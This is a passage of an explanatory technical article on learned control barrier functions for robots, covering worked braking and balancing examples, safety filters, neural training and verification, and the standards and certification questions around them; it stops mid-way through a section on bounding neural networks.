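# Who certifies that a robot's learned barrier function is valid

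## What a learned barrier function is and what it means for one to be valid

A barrier function assigns a number to each situation a moving machine can be in. If the number is zero or more, the controller has some way to keep the machine safe from then on. Software between the controller and the motors uses the number to override dangerous commands. Engineers have used barrier functions on cars, drones and walking robots, and *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes their use on an F-16 jet. For a simple machine, an engineer can write the function down and prove in a few lines that it is valid. For complicated machines, it has become common to train a neural network instead, which does not come with a proof. Someone then has to supply the proof, someone has to check it, and a company has to take responsibility for the robot.

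Take a mobile robot driving straight at a person who is standing still. Two numbers describe the situation at any moment: the distance $d$ to the person and the speed $v$ at which the gap is closing. Together they are the robot's *state*. The controller's *command* $u$ is an acceleration, and the hardware can deliver anything from $-a$ (full braking) to $+a$. The *model* is the pair of equations

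$$\dot d = -v, \qquad \dot v = u,$$

where a dot means rate of change. The gap shrinks at the closing speed, and the command sets how fast the speed changes. The model covers a single approach, so a robot that has stopped stays stopped. The *safe set* is the collection of states that the designers have declared acceptable, here every state with $d \ge 0$, meaning that the robot has not run into the person. (A real design would add some clearance.)

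A robot can be inside the safe set and already past saving. Let $a$ be 2 m/s², and put the robot 3 m away at 4 m/s. There has been no contact, but stopping from 4 m/s takes $v^2/(2a) = 4$ m, so contact follows one second later even under full braking. The barrier function for this robot subtracts the stopping distance from the gap:

$$h = d - \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

The barrier function $h$ is the distance, in metres, that would remain after an emergency stop. At 4 m/s, $h$ is 2 when the robot is 6 m away and 0 when it is 4 m away, which is where full braking must begin. The states with $h \ge 0$ make up the *protected region*. This region is smaller than the safe set, and a robot that starts anywhere in it can stay in it.

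### The barrier condition

Simulating every possible future would be one way to confirm that last claim. The barrier condition replaces the simulation with a test at each state separately, on how fast $h$ is changing there. Write the model as $\dot x = f(x) + g(x)u$, where $x$ is the state, $f(x)$ is the motion that happens whatever the command, and $g(x)u$ is what the command adds. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, call $h$ a control barrier function if the region $h \ge 0$ lies wholly inside the safe set and every state in that region satisfies

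$$\sup_{u \in U} \; \nabla h(x) \cdot \big( f(x) + g(x)u \big) \;\ge\; -\alpha(h(x)).$$

The expression after "sup" is the rate at which $h$ changes when the robot is in state $x$ and receives command $u$. The set $U$ holds the commands that the hardware can deliver, and "sup" gives the highest rate they can produce. On the right, $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$. Designers commonly use $\alpha(h) = \gamma h$ with a positive constant $\gamma$. So $h$ may fall quickly while it is large, more slowly as it shrinks, and not at all once it reaches zero. With the linear choice, $h$ decays at worst like $e^{-\gamma t}$, which approaches zero without crossing it. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) states the resulting theorem: a controller keeps the robot in the region if it always meets the inequality, its commands vary smoothly enough with the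 state, and $h$ is not flat at the region's edge.

For the braking robot, the rate of change of $h$ is $-v - (v/a)u$. Under full braking, $u = -a$, this becomes $-v + v = 0$, because the gap and the stopping distance shrink equally fast. Since $-\alpha(h) \le 0$ when $h \ge 0$, the condition holds throughout the protected region. The region also lies inside the safe set, because $h \ge 0$ implies $d \ge v^2/(2a) \ge 0$. Together, these two results prove that $h$ is valid without checking the region's infinitely many states one by one.

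The same function fails the test outside the region, where $h$ is negative. The inequality requires $h$ to rise there, but full braking can only hold it constant. Whether this makes the function invalid depends on where the condition must hold, and published definitions differ. Vertovec and colleagues require it inside the region. Ames, Coogan and colleagues require it over a domain that may extend further, which adds a guarantee that the controller will bring the machine back if noise or modelling error pushes it out. Bhave and Khound (2026), in *Transferable Neural CBFs via Generalized Closure*, impose it only in a thin band around $h = 0$. Calling a barrier function valid therefore requires specifying the states at which the condition must hold.

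Validity also depends on which commands are available. Ames, Grizzle and Tabuada, in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control*, showed why in 2014 with a simulated car closing on a slower one. Their rule for a safe gap was 1.8 seconds of travel. A barrier function built from that rule alone preserved the gap, but only by exceeding their braking limit of 0.3 g. They then added a second function that also subtracts the distance by which the gap shrinks while the car slows to the leader's speed at 0.3 g. With this function added, the car began braking earlier and stayed within the limit. (With the leader's speed and the 1.8 seconds set to zero, their formula becomes the robot's $d - v^2/(2a)$.) Validity depends on the model in the same way. On a floor where the robot can brake at only 1 m/s², stopping from 4 m/s takes 8 m, and a function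 computed with $a = 2$ is no longer valid.

In the 1940s, Nagumo worked out when a system stays inside a set. Prajna and Jadbabaie gave the idea its current name in 2004, in *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates*. Their function is positive on every unsafe state and zero or negative on every starting state, and it never increases at a point where it equals zero, so no path from a starting state can reach an unsafe one. (The robot's $h$ has the opposite sign; the literature uses both conventions.) Their systems had disturbances but no command to choose. Wieland and Allgöwer added commands in 2007, and early conditions of this kind did not let $h$ fall at all. That would be absurd for the braking robot, which would have to brake hard for a person a hundred metres away, because only full braking keeps $h$ from falling while the robot moves. The 2014 cruise-control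 paper loosened the requirement, and Ames, Xu and colleagues (2017), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, developed the form above, in which $h$ may fall at up to $\alpha(h)$.

### What a safety filter does with it

The barrier condition enters the robot's software through a *safety filter*. At each control step the ordinary controller proposes a command $u_{\text{nom}}$, chosen for the task with no thought of safety, and the filter solves a small optimisation problem. *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) gives the usual form:

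$$u^* = \arg\min_{u \in U} \| u - u_{\text{nom}} \|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \nabla h(x) \cdot \big( f(x) + g(x)u \big) \ge -\gamma h(x).$$

The filter issues the permitted command closest to the proposed one. If the proposed command already satisfies the inequality, the filter leaves it unchanged. *Characterizing Smooth Safety Filters via the Implicit Function Theorem* (2023) calls such a filter "minimally invasive". The command enters the inequality linearly, so finding the closest permitted command is a quadratic program, which standard software can solve while the robot is moving.

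For the braking robot, the inequality reduces to $u \le a(\gamma h / v - 1)$. At 4 m/s, with $a = 2$ m/s², the highest acceleration the filter allows is as follows.

| Distance | $h$ | $\gamma = 0.5$ | $\gamma = 1$ | $\gamma = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 6 m | −0.5 m/s² | +1 m/s² | no restriction |
| 8 m | 4 m | −1 m/s² | 0 | no restriction |
| 6 m | 2 m | −1.5 m/s² | −1 m/s² | 0 |
| 4 m | 0 | −2 m/s² | −2 m/s² | −2 m/s² |

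A small $\gamma$ makes the robot slow early and gently, while a large one does not slow it until late. Every column ends in full braking at 4 m. For this robot, the choice of $\gamma$ affects comfort and throughput but not validity.

If $h$ is valid, the optimisation problem has a solution at every state in the protected region. If $h$ is invalid, the robot can reach a state where no command in $U$ satisfies the inequality. The software then has to do something else, such as brake hard, and the theorem no longer applies.

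### Learning the function from samples

A robot that brakes in a straight line doesn't need a neural network, because its barrier function can subtract the stopping distance, $v^2/(2a)$, from the distance to the obstacle. Stopping distance is harder to calculate for aircraft. Bhave and Khound consider one that can only produce thrust along the direction its body points. If it is climbing towards an obstacle, it can slow down only by cutting thrust, so its deceleration is at most the acceleration of gravity. If it is descending towards the same obstacle, it can brake with its full thrust minus gravity. Its stopping distance depends on direction, tilt and spin as well as speed, and has no similarly simple formula.

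General methods for constructing a barrier function are impractical for large systems. Sum-of-squares programming scales poorly and requires polynomial equations. Another method computes the largest possible protected region on a grid of states. Bhave and Khound did this for their simplest vehicle with 81 points along each of three axes, about half a million in all. A quadrotor's state has twelve numbers, so the same resolution would take roughly $8 \times 10^{22}$ points. That leaves design by hand, which takes "a good deal of intuition and luck", according to Dawson, Gao and Fan's *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (2022).

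Handmade functions also tend to be either too cautious or wrong. Bhave and Khound launched a simulated aircraft at speed towards obstacles 288 times and counted how many launch states each barrier function accepted, meaning that it placed them in its protected region. A handmade function on a cautious setting accepted 24, none of which crashed. A looser setting accepted 138, of which 26 crashed, and an even looser one accepted 235, of which 84 crashed. The learned function accepted 70, none of which crashed. On the simplest vehicle, a point that can accelerate in any direction, a well-tuned handmade function did better than the learned one, accepting 205 launches to its 187, with no crashes among those either accepted.

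Training starts from a random sample of states. Dawson and colleagues work through the case of a satellite that has to hold its position near another, neither too close nor too far. They draw 100,000 states, each consisting of six numbers, and label them safe or unsafe. They then adjust a network with two hidden layers of 256 units to reduce a penalty which, with the sign of $h$ turned round to match the robot's, reads

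$$L = \frac{100}{N_{\text{safe}}} \sum_{\text{safe}} \max(-h(x_i), 0) + \frac{100}{N_{\text{unsafe}}} \sum_{\text{unsafe}} \max(h(x_i), 0) + \frac{1}{N} \sum_{\text{all}} r(x_i).$$

The penalty grows when $h$ is negative at a safe state or positive at an unsafe one. The term $r(x_i)$ is how much the barrier condition must be relaxed at $x_i$ for the filter to have a solution.

Bhave and Khound label a state unsafe if a simulated robot that brakes from it ends up inside the obstacle's safety margin. By that kind of rule, the robot at 3 m and 4 m/s counts as unsafe even though it hasn't touched anyone.

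Dawson and colleagues warn that "zero empirical loss does not guarantee that the certificate is valid". The penalty covers only the sampled states, and the gaps between them are large. Spreading 100,000 points evenly over six dimensions gives fewer than seven values along each axis, and spreading them over a quadrotor's twelve dimensions gives fewer than three. The penalty is also an average, so a small cluster of bad failures can have little effect on it.

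Random samples can miss the states in which a machine spends much of its time. Bhave and Khound trained one quadrotor barrier function that met the condition on at least 99.9% of the states they sampled near the boundary. At hover, with the body not rotating, it met the condition on only 69.6%. The network's inputs described the rotation partly by its overall rate, which has a kink at zero, and a random draw almost never lands exactly on zero. A network with better-chosen inputs reached 99.1% at hover. The researchers knew to check hover because of a mathematical analysis, and more random sampling of the same kind would not have revealed the problem.

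A function can be valid despite a high penalty. A function that protects a smaller region than the labels allow incurs a penalty for every safe state it leaves out, but the barrier condition may still hold everywhere it needs to.

Some methods build the proof into training, so that zero loss does prove the barrier function valid. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026) computes the penalty over whole sets of states that together cover the region, using conservative bounds. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) obtains a similar guarantee for monotone networks, whose output moves in only one direction as an input grows.

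Ordinary training produces only a *candidate* barrier function, and Vertovec and colleagues describe proving a candidate valid as the computational bottleneck of the whole approach. A proof also does not carry over to a network trained to imitate the proven function. In *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions*, Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025) design a filter with formal guarantees and offer a learned approximation for when computing time is short. They note that the guarantees apply only to the exact version.

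### Four jobs called certifying

Prajna and Jadbabaie call the function itself a certificate, since its existence proves the system safe. Dawson and colleagues use "neural certificates" for trained networks, including ones that nobody has verified. Vertovec and colleagues use "certification" to mean running a program that tests the inequalities. A factory manager who asks for a robot's certificate wants a document from an assessor. These meanings involve four different pieces of work, which different people may have to do.

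Someone has to specify what safe means. Whoever wrote the specification for the braking robot required only that it avoid contact, and assumed that the brakes deliver 2 m/s² and that the person stands still. Suppose the person instead walks toward the robot at 1.5 m/s. A robot that starts full braking from 4 m/s at a distance of 4 m needs two seconds and the full 4 m to stop, and the person would cover 3 m in that time. The earlier proof is still correct, but the robot hits the person. No verifier can find this mistake, because verification starts from the specification, so finding it takes people who know the workplace.

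Proving that the function meets the specification is a mathematical task, and whoever trained the network may do it as well as anyone. For a neural network, the proof usually requires a program that checks the entire region. This can be hard, as Prajna and Jadbabaie noted in 2004 for far simpler functions.

The proof needs a checker who did not produce it. The checker has to confirm that the proof covers the network installed on the robot, uses the actual command limits of the robot's brakes, and leaves no part of the region unexamined. For example, someone who read only Bhave and Khound's central theorem would think they had shown more than they claim. The theorem is sound, but they tested its assumptions on samples, and they say the result is "a statistical estimate of where they hold, not a proof".

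When a company signs for a product, it legally declares that the whole machine, including its brakes, sensors and instructions, is fit to sell, and it accepts the consequences if that is false. The barrier function is one item in that declaration. For some machines with learned safety functions, EU law requires an outside body to assess the product before the manufacturer may sign.

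## Deciding what the barrier is relied on for and writing the claim

How much the manufacturer's declaration relies on the barrier function depends on what else would stop the robot. Suppose the braking robot works in a warehouse and has a safety-rated laser scanner that applies the brakes when anything comes too close. If the learned barrier function is wrong, the scanner stops the robot and work is delayed by a few seconds. Without the scanner, the same error could injure someone, so the learned barrier function is a *safety function*, meaning that its failure would immediately raise the risk of injury.

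The two designs need very different amounts of proof. Hess, Piscol and colleagues (2026), in *Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control*, write the risk as a product,

$$R \cdot P_E \cdot P_C \cdot P_S,$$

where $R$ is how often the machine behaves hazardously, $P_E$ the probability that this leads to a critical event, $P_C$ the probability that nothing brings the event under control, and $P_S$ the probability of severe harm if so. A scanner lowers $P_C$. Say the manufacturer will accept one serious collision in 10 million hours, and that every uncontrolled approach ends in one. If the scanner fails in one dangerous approach out of 10,000, the learned function may allow such an approach every 1,000 hours. Without the scanner it may allow one in 10 million hours. The multiplication assumes that the two fail independently, and a film of dust that blinds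 the scanner might also corrupt the distance reading that the barrier function uses.

The choice also affects whether EU law requires an outside assessment, because the law singles out safety functions with "self-evolving behaviour".

### Where the standards place a learned barrier function

*Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report from the standards bodies ISO and IEC usually cited as TR 5469, describes the options. Functional safety is the part of a machine's safety that depends on its control system working correctly. AI can be part of a safety function, as when a learned barrier function is the robot's only protection. A safety function without AI can guard equipment that AI controls, as the scanner does. Engineers can also use AI to design a safety function that contains no AI. For example, they might train a network to find out how a drone's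 stopping distance varies with tilt and spin, then write a cautious formula by hand and install only the formula.

The report, which the Bureau of Indian Standards (2024) adopted unchanged, also grades AI by its influence on safety. At level A1, AI can make decisions automatically inside a safety-related system. At level C, it is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly. At level D, it is separated well enough to have no effect. A learned filter above a scanner is at level C, since it changes how often the scanner has to act.

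A manufacturer can get this classification wrong without noticing. For example, a scanner that triggers at 4 m leaves enough room to stop the robot from 4 m/s in front of someone standing still. But if the motors can reach 6 m/s and only the learned filter holds the speed down, the scanner can't be relied on, because stopping from 6 m/s takes 9 m. The filter is then part of the safety function, even if the design documents classify it differently. Adding a conventional speed limiter to the motor drive would take the filter out of the safety function again. The filter is outside the safety function only if the scanner and limiter would still stop the robot in time when the barrier function returned arbitrary numbers.

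TR 5469 has a second scale, for how well engineers can check the technology. Existing standards are enough for class I. Class II needs additional methods that engineers can identify. For class III, no known methods would reduce the risk enough, and ISO and IEC offer no route to using it at any level except D. ISO and IEC expect deep-learning models to fall mostly into classes II and III, so a network that nobody can check is a problem even with a scanner beneath it. A proof of the barrier condition could move a network from class III to class II, though this is an inference from the definitions. At every level except D, the system must stop learning before it goes into service.

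TR 5469 presents barrier functions as a conventional supervisor around an AI controller. The supervisor computes which states are recoverable and restricts the AI's commands accordingly. If the barrier function is learned, the supervisor uses AI too. ISO and IEC permit AI in a monitor, but they expect the manufacturer to justify how independent the monitor is of the system it monitors.

A technical report gives guidance, so an assessor cannot require a manufacturer to follow it. The planned successor, the technical specification TS 22440, is meant to supply requirements in Part 1, guidance in Part 2 and examples in Part 3. The German standards institute DIN lists the same uses of AI in its entry for Part 1, *Artificial intelligence*, and adds AI that helps to verify a safety function as well as design it. The examples volume, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems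 — Part 3*, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026. ISO and IEC do not appear to have published any part since.

### Runtime assurance

Engineers call the general arrangement *runtime assurance*. A complex controller drives the robot, a monitor watches it, and a simple controller that engineers have good reason to trust takes over when the monitor detects trouble. This is attractive because only the monitor and the simple controller need strong proof.

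The monitor has to hand control to the simple controller while that controller can still succeed. For the braking robot, the simple controller is full braking, and the monitor can use the handwritten $h = d - v^2/(2a)$. A monitor that checks 20 times a second cannot wait until $h$ reaches zero, because before the next check a robot at 4 m/s could accelerate to 4.1 m/s and cover 20 cm, and it would then need 4.2 m to stop. The monitor must therefore step in at 4.4 m instead of 4 m. With this monitor in place, the manufacturer can use a learned function to make the robot drive more smoothly without relying on it for safety.

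A quadrotor has no such formula, so Bhave and Khound added a look-ahead. After the filter chose a command, the software simulated one step of 0.05 seconds followed by 26 steps of braking, and accepted the command if the learned barrier function stayed at zero or above throughout. Otherwise it tried more cautious commands and, if they failed too, braked. With both the barrier function and the look-ahead, the simulated quadrotor had no collisions in 576 flights from rest. Without the look-ahead it had 5 collisions in 576 flights, and with the look-ahead but no barrier constraint in the filter it had 10 in 288. Neither part alone accounts for the good result, and Bhave and Khound point out that the fallback devices are uncertified. The look-ahead also uses the same learned function as the filter, so if that function wrongly classifies a state as safe, both may fail to detect the danger.

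Hess and colleagues found in April 2026 that it was still unclear how far safety filters contribute to functional safety under the industrial standards. An engineer can prove a good deal about a filter without knowing how much credit an assessor will give it.

### Should a learned function ever be the safety function?

The first argument against relying on a learned barrier for safety is that assessors know how to check machines that fit the established standards. These standards assume that engineers specify the behaviour fully at design time, can list the possible faults, and validate the machine once. Negri (2026) argues in *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots*, a proposal from Amazon Robotics, that none of these assumptions holds for large fleets of robots that use machine learning. Some standards forbid AI in safety functions, according to TR 5469.

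Robotics 24/7's *Rethinking robotic safety* makes the related complaint that neural models "are not inherently deterministic", and calls for a safety architecture that behaves predictably even when AI perception fails. The complaint is slightly inaccurate for a barrier function, because a trained network with fixed weights normally gives the same output for the same input. The difficulty is with states that nobody tested, so the argument for a predictable layer underneath still holds. Negri's proposal shows why such a layer is needed. It requires the robot's AI perception to detect hazards in at least 98% of 50,000 test scenarios, and a system could meet that target while missing hazards in 1,000 of them.

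However, conventional protection can restrict a robot more than necessary. Negri would limit a warehouse robot to 1 m/s within 2 m of a person and to 0.5 m/s within 1 m. If the robot brakes at 2 m/s² after a delay of 0.1 seconds, and the person walks towards it at 1.5 m/s, it could still stop in time from 1.5 m/s at 2 m and from 0.8 m/s at 1 m. The fixed limits therefore reduce this robot's usable speed near people by about a third. According to TR 5469, simple limits can restrict a learned controller until it does little more than imitate the limiter.

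Overcautious hand-designed barrier functions also reduce performance. In *Model-Free Barrier Functions via Implicit Evading Maneuvers*, Squires, Konda and colleagues (2021) constructed cases in which a barrier function labelled two fixed-wing aircraft unsafe no matter how far apart they started. They proposed building the function from data instead. A manufacturer can use such a function and still keep the scanner, accepting the occasional unnecessary stop.

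### Robots that fall when they stop

Stopping may be dangerous for a legged robot. A wheeled robot stays where it is when its power is off, but a humanoid can fall onto the person it was supposed to protect. It may need to sit down or crouch first, which takes time and requires the balance controller to keep working after something else has failed. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, argues that automation teams should define approved exit states for robots in advance. For a humanoid, the controller that reaches such a state is far from simple, so runtime assurance loses much of its appeal. This is the strongest reason to include a more capable barrier function in the safety function, although it doesn't make the barrier function any easier to prove.

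The standard intended for these machines, ISO 25785-1 (*Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*), is unfinished. It covers robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. In June 2026 it was a committee draft open for consultation. In September, Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) reported on a guide that had examined five ISO texts for humanoid and legged robots, including this one, and found none published. Novanta, which takes part in the working group, says development began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which would end in mid-2028. Humanoids may leave their safety cages before then. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, expected this within 18 months of October 2026.

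ISO's proposal for ISO 25785-1 describes a gap in existing standards. The standard for driverless trucks excludes actively balanced robots, the industrial-robot standard does not address the risks of a robot moving around, and the service-robot standard does not address industrial sites. ISO 25785-1 will close part of this gap, since it applies only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. A separate second part, on integrating the robots into installations, is planned.

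China may add its own rules. According to *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), its industry ministry opened a consultation for 3 to 9 December 2026 on whether to start projects for mandatory humanoid standards, including ones for mechanical and electrical safety. The standards are therefore some way off.

### What certificates on the market cover

Manufacturers can already buy certified protection for robots that work without fences. The MR-1, an industrial arm from Mantis Robotics, has a certificate from the Finnish subsidiary of the inspection company SGS. The certificate covers ISO 10218-1, on industrial robots, and ISO 13849-1, on safety-related control systems, according to Robotics 24/7's *Mantis Robotics achieves safety certification for fenceless, high-speed industrial robot*. Mantis told Rocking Robots that the arm has 47 safety functions, all certified to performance level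 d, the second-highest of five grades. It presents these functions as a foundation for AI-driven robots.

Sensory Robotics sells the SR-1, which watches the space around a robot, slows the robot as someone approaches and stops it if they get too close. Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *Sensory Robotics Launches UL-Certified 3D Virtual Robot Safety System* reports that the SR-1 is certified to UL 1740 and validated to performance level d, with a dangerous failure rate of $1.73 \times 10^{-7}$ per hour. Both products could provide the conventional layer under a learned barrier function, but their certificates would not cover the barrier function itself.

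3Laws Robotics, a Californian company, comes closest to selling a barrier function as a product. Its Supervisor software enforces safety limits on robots made by other companies. According to a Robotics Press profile, 3Laws calls the software certifiable rather than certified, and no customer is publicly known to have obtained certification for a system whose safety case cites it. 3Laws markets the software as an alternative to AI, contrasting it in its trade-association entry, *3Laws Robotics*, with "AI techniques that often produce unpredictable results". A learned version would be harder to certify.

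China Money Network's *TÜV Rheinland Certifies Multiple Robot Products at IFA 2026* (2026) also lists electrical, mechanical and functional safety certificates for a humanoid, the AGIBOT A3 Ultra. A buyer still needs to know which safety functions the functional safety certificate covers, because a certified emergency stop, though useful, is little evidence that the robot avoids people.

### A claim for the braking robot

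Once the manufacturer has decided what the barrier function is for, someone has to write down what it is supposed to guarantee. The claim implicit in the earlier example, that the robot never touches anyone, failed as soon as the person started walking. A better one allows for a person who approaches at up to $w$ metres per second while the robot brakes. Braking takes $v/a$ seconds, so the barrier function becomes

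$$h = d - \frac{v^2}{2a} - \frac{wv}{a}.$$

Here $v$ is the robot's own speed. Under full braking, $h$ changes at the rate $w$ minus the person's actual speed, which is never negative if $w$ is a correct limit on walking speed. With $w = 1.5$ m/s and $a = 2$ m/s², a robot travelling at 4 m/s must start braking 7 m away instead of 4 m. A delay of 0.15 seconds before the brakes act adds about 0.8 m, and allowing for an error of 0.1 m in the distance reading brings the total to 7.9 m.

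A learned barrier function for the same robot might protect a region of a different shape, but it would need the same claim: *while the robot is moving, it will not touch a person, provided that the following entries hold.* The numbers are illustrative.

| Item | Entry for the braking robot | Who can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Safe set | No contact with a person while the robot is moving | Manufacturer's safety engineers, with the people who run the warehouse |
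| Range of states | Speeds up to 4 m/s; one person ahead, up to 25 m away | Engineers who trained and checked the network |
| Model | The gap shrinks at the robot's speed plus the person's; the command sets the robot's acceleration | Control engineers |
| Disturbance limits | Person approaches at up to 1.5 m/s; distance reading wrong by at most 0.1 m | Site operator for walking speed, sensor supplier for the error |
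| Command limits | At least 2 m/s² of braking, fully loaded and with worn brakes | Brake supplier, confirmed by the manufacturer's tests |
| Update rate | A new command every 0.05 s, taking effect within another 0.1 s | Software and electronics engineers |
| Software version | Exact files for the network, the filter and its settings | Software team |
| Operating conditions | Indoors, dry level floor, no running, at most 20 robots on site | Integrator and site operator |

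The claim includes the words "while the robot is moving" because braking cannot prevent someone from walking into a parked robot. The safety engineers and site representatives should agree on the claim's wording before anyone labels the training data.

A robot can leave the range of states its claim covers during ordinary operation. Bhave and Khound checked their quadrotor with roll and pitch up to 0.5 radians (28.6°). In one flight it reached 29.6° and stayed outside the checked range for seven steps, about a third of a second. Nothing went wrong, but their results gave no assurance about the barrier function during that time.

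Some entries can become false without anyone changing the robot. In one of Negri's accident scenarios, 50 robots run on a site designed for 20, and the extra traffic raises the system's delay from 22 to 180 milliseconds. The braking robot and the person walking towards it approach each other at 5.5 m/s, so the additional delay uses up 87 cm of the gap between them. The integrator who adds the robots may never have seen the delay figure in the claim, and the engineers who wrote the claim may not hear about the new robots. The manufacturer can supply the figure with the robot, but somebody at the site has to be responsible for checking it.

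Safety engineers call the set of permitted conditions the *operational design domain*. Hess and colleagues explain that some standards for automated vehicles also require the machine to detect when it is approaching or leaving that domain and to have a fallback ready. The claim should therefore include the fallback and how quickly it acts. Negri would have the robot slow to 0.5 m/s within two seconds of detecting unfamiliar inputs or a failing sensor. At its top speed of 2 m/s, it could travel nearly 4 m in that time.

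### Why the environment belongs in the claim

The braking robot's table specifies a level floor. On a 5% downhill slope, gravity reduces the braking deceleration by about 0.5 m/s², so stopping from 4 m/s takes 5.3 m instead of 4 m. Going up the same slope, it takes 3.2 m. A barrier function that receives only distance and speed gives the same output in both cases, and more training on the same inputs would not change that.

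Bhave and Khound produced this kind of failure in a simulated aircraft that flies in a vertical plane. They wanted one network that would work for any obstacle, so they described the aircraft's state relative to the obstacle: distance, speed towards it and across it, size, tilt relative to the line between them, and spin. One version left out the bearing, meaning whether the aircraft was above, below or beside the obstacle. The speed $v_r$ at which the aircraft moves away from the obstacle changes at the rate

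$$\dot v_r = T\cos\psi - g\,e + \frac{v_\perp^2}{\rho},$$

where $T$ is the thrust per unit of mass, $\psi$ the angle between the thrust and the line from the obstacle to the aircraft, $v_\perp$ the speed across that line, and $\rho$ the distance to the obstacle's centre. Gravity enters through $g\,e$, with $e$ running from $+1$ directly above the obstacle to $-1$ directly below. Rotate the whole scene around the obstacle and every input to the network stays the same, but gravity still points down. The same command then has a different effect, and the network has no way of knowing.

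They trained barrier functions with and without the bearing in the same way, then launched the aircraft fast from below an obstacle, where it can brake least. In the 65 launches where braking alone could have prevented a collision, the aircraft collided 16 times without the bearing and 5 times with it, a difference unlikely to be due to chance ($p = 0.008$). In 203 such launches from above, where braking is stronger, it collided 4 times without the bearing and 5 times with it, so testing only from above would not have revealed the problem with leaving the bearing out.

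The designer can safely leave out the bearing by requiring the barrier condition to hold for the worst possible bearing. The aircraft then has to assume the weak braking it has from below wherever it is. The trained network did not do this. If the claim names the environment, the designer can choose between supplying the missing information and accepting worse performance. If the claim is only "valid for any obstacle", nobody has a reason to ask about gravity.

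Even the version with the bearing was checked only on a sample. Bhave and Khound drew small boxes of states at random and used a verifier to test the barrier condition over each whole box. For the aircraft, the verifier proved the condition on 97.2% of 1,431 boxes. Its bounds are conservative, so the condition may also hold in the remaining boxes, but Bhave and Khound have no proof for those or for the space between boxes.

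Their obstacles were also stationary spheres, and the theorem that extends the result to many obstacles assumes that some command satisfies all the constraints at once. On maps with six to ten obstacles and narrow gaps, the quadrotor collided once in 288 flights with a one-step look-ahead and never with the longer one. A claim based on this work would have to state the maximum number of obstacles, the minimum distance between them, that they are stationary, and which look-ahead the software uses.

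## Proving the barrier condition over every state

Once the claim has fixed the model, the command limits and the range of states, a verifier has to show that the barrier condition holds at every state in that range. It divides the range into small regions called *cells* and calculates a lower bound on the condition's value across each cell. If that bound is zero or more, the condition holds at all of the cell's infinitely many states.

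### A proof by hand

Take a balancing machine described by one number, its lean $x$. Left alone, it tips further at a rate equal to its lean, and a motor pushes it one way or the other:

$$\dot x = x + u, \qquad |u| \le 1.5.$$

The candidate $h = 1 - x^2$ protects leans between −1 and 1. With $\alpha(h) = h$, the barrier condition has three terms. The machine's own tipping changes $h$ at the rate $-2x^2$. The best command, which pushes against the lean at full strength, adds $3|x|$. The allowance $\alpha(h)$ adds $1 - x^2$. The condition is therefore

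$$1 + 3|x| - 3x^2 \ge 0.$$

Left and right are symmetrical, so the verifier only needs to check leans from 0 to 1. It finds the range of each term over a cell and adds the ranges.

| Cell | Tipping, $-2x^2$ | Command, $3x$ | Allowance, $1-x^2$ | Sum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | −2 to 0 | 0 to 3 | 0 to 1 | −2 to 4 | unclear, split |
| 0 to 0.5 | −0.5 to 0 | 0 to 1.5 | 0.75 to 1 | 0.25 to 2.5 | holds |
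| 0.5 to 1 | −2 to −0.5 | 1.5 to 3 | 0 to 0.75 | −0.5 to 3.25 | unclear, split |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | −1.125 to −0.5 | 1.5 to 2.25 | 0.44 to 0.75 | 0.81 to 2.5 | holds |
| 0.75 to 1 | −2 to −1.125 | 2.25 to 3 | 0 to 0.44 | 0.25 to 2.31 | holds |

The −2 in the first row combines the tipping at $x = 1$ with the command term at $x = 0$, so it does not correspond to any real state. Smaller cells reduce this mismatch. The three cells that pass cover everything from 0 to 1, so the condition holds throughout the protected region. The verifier also has to confirm that $h$ is negative at every unsafe state. If the designers declare leans up to 1.2 safe, $h$ is below −0.44 at every larger lean, which completes the proof.

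If the motor can supply only 0.9, the condition becomes $1 + 1.8|x| - 3x^2 \ge 0$. At $x = 1$ the left side is −0.2, because the machine tips outward at a rate of 1 and the motor can cancel only 0.9 of it. One such *counterexample* proves the function invalid, so the verifier can stop.

Cutting the failing states out of the protected region would not repair the function. The condition fails only beyond a lean of about 0.95, but at that lean the machine still tips outward at a rate of 0.05 under full power. The condition holds there only because $h$ is still slightly positive and is therefore allowed to decrease. The designer needs a different function, such as $0.64 - x^2$, which protects leans up to 0.8. Over that range, the left side of the condition never drops below 0.16.

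A verifier can also fail to prove that a valid function is valid. The weak motor can hold a lean of at most 0.9, and $0.81 - x^2$ protects exactly that range. At the edge of the range, the left side of the condition is zero. Adding up ranges then gives a slightly negative lower bound for the last cell, however small the cell is, so the verifier never stops splitting. The handwritten function for the braking robot has the same problem, because full braking only just stops $h$ from falling. Algebra can handle such a case, but a designer who plans to use a verifier should leave some margin.

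### Bounding a neural network

For a learned barrier function, the verifier needs bounds on the network's output and on its gradient, the rate at which the output changes with each state variable. Vertovec and colleagues obtain both by *linear bound propagation*. Their network alternates weighted sums with an activation function called tanh, an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1. Within one cell, the input to each tanh stays inside a known interval, so the verifier can enclose that part of the curve between two straight lines. Weighted sums of linear functions are also linear, so the verifier can carry these bounds through the network layer by layer. The result is two linear functions of the state, one below the network's output throughout the cell and one above it.

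Straight lines usually give tighter bounds than ranges because they keep track of the state. In the balancing example, $x^2 \le x$ for any lean between 0 and 1, so

$$1 + 3x - 3x^2 \ge 1 + 3x - 3x = 1.$$

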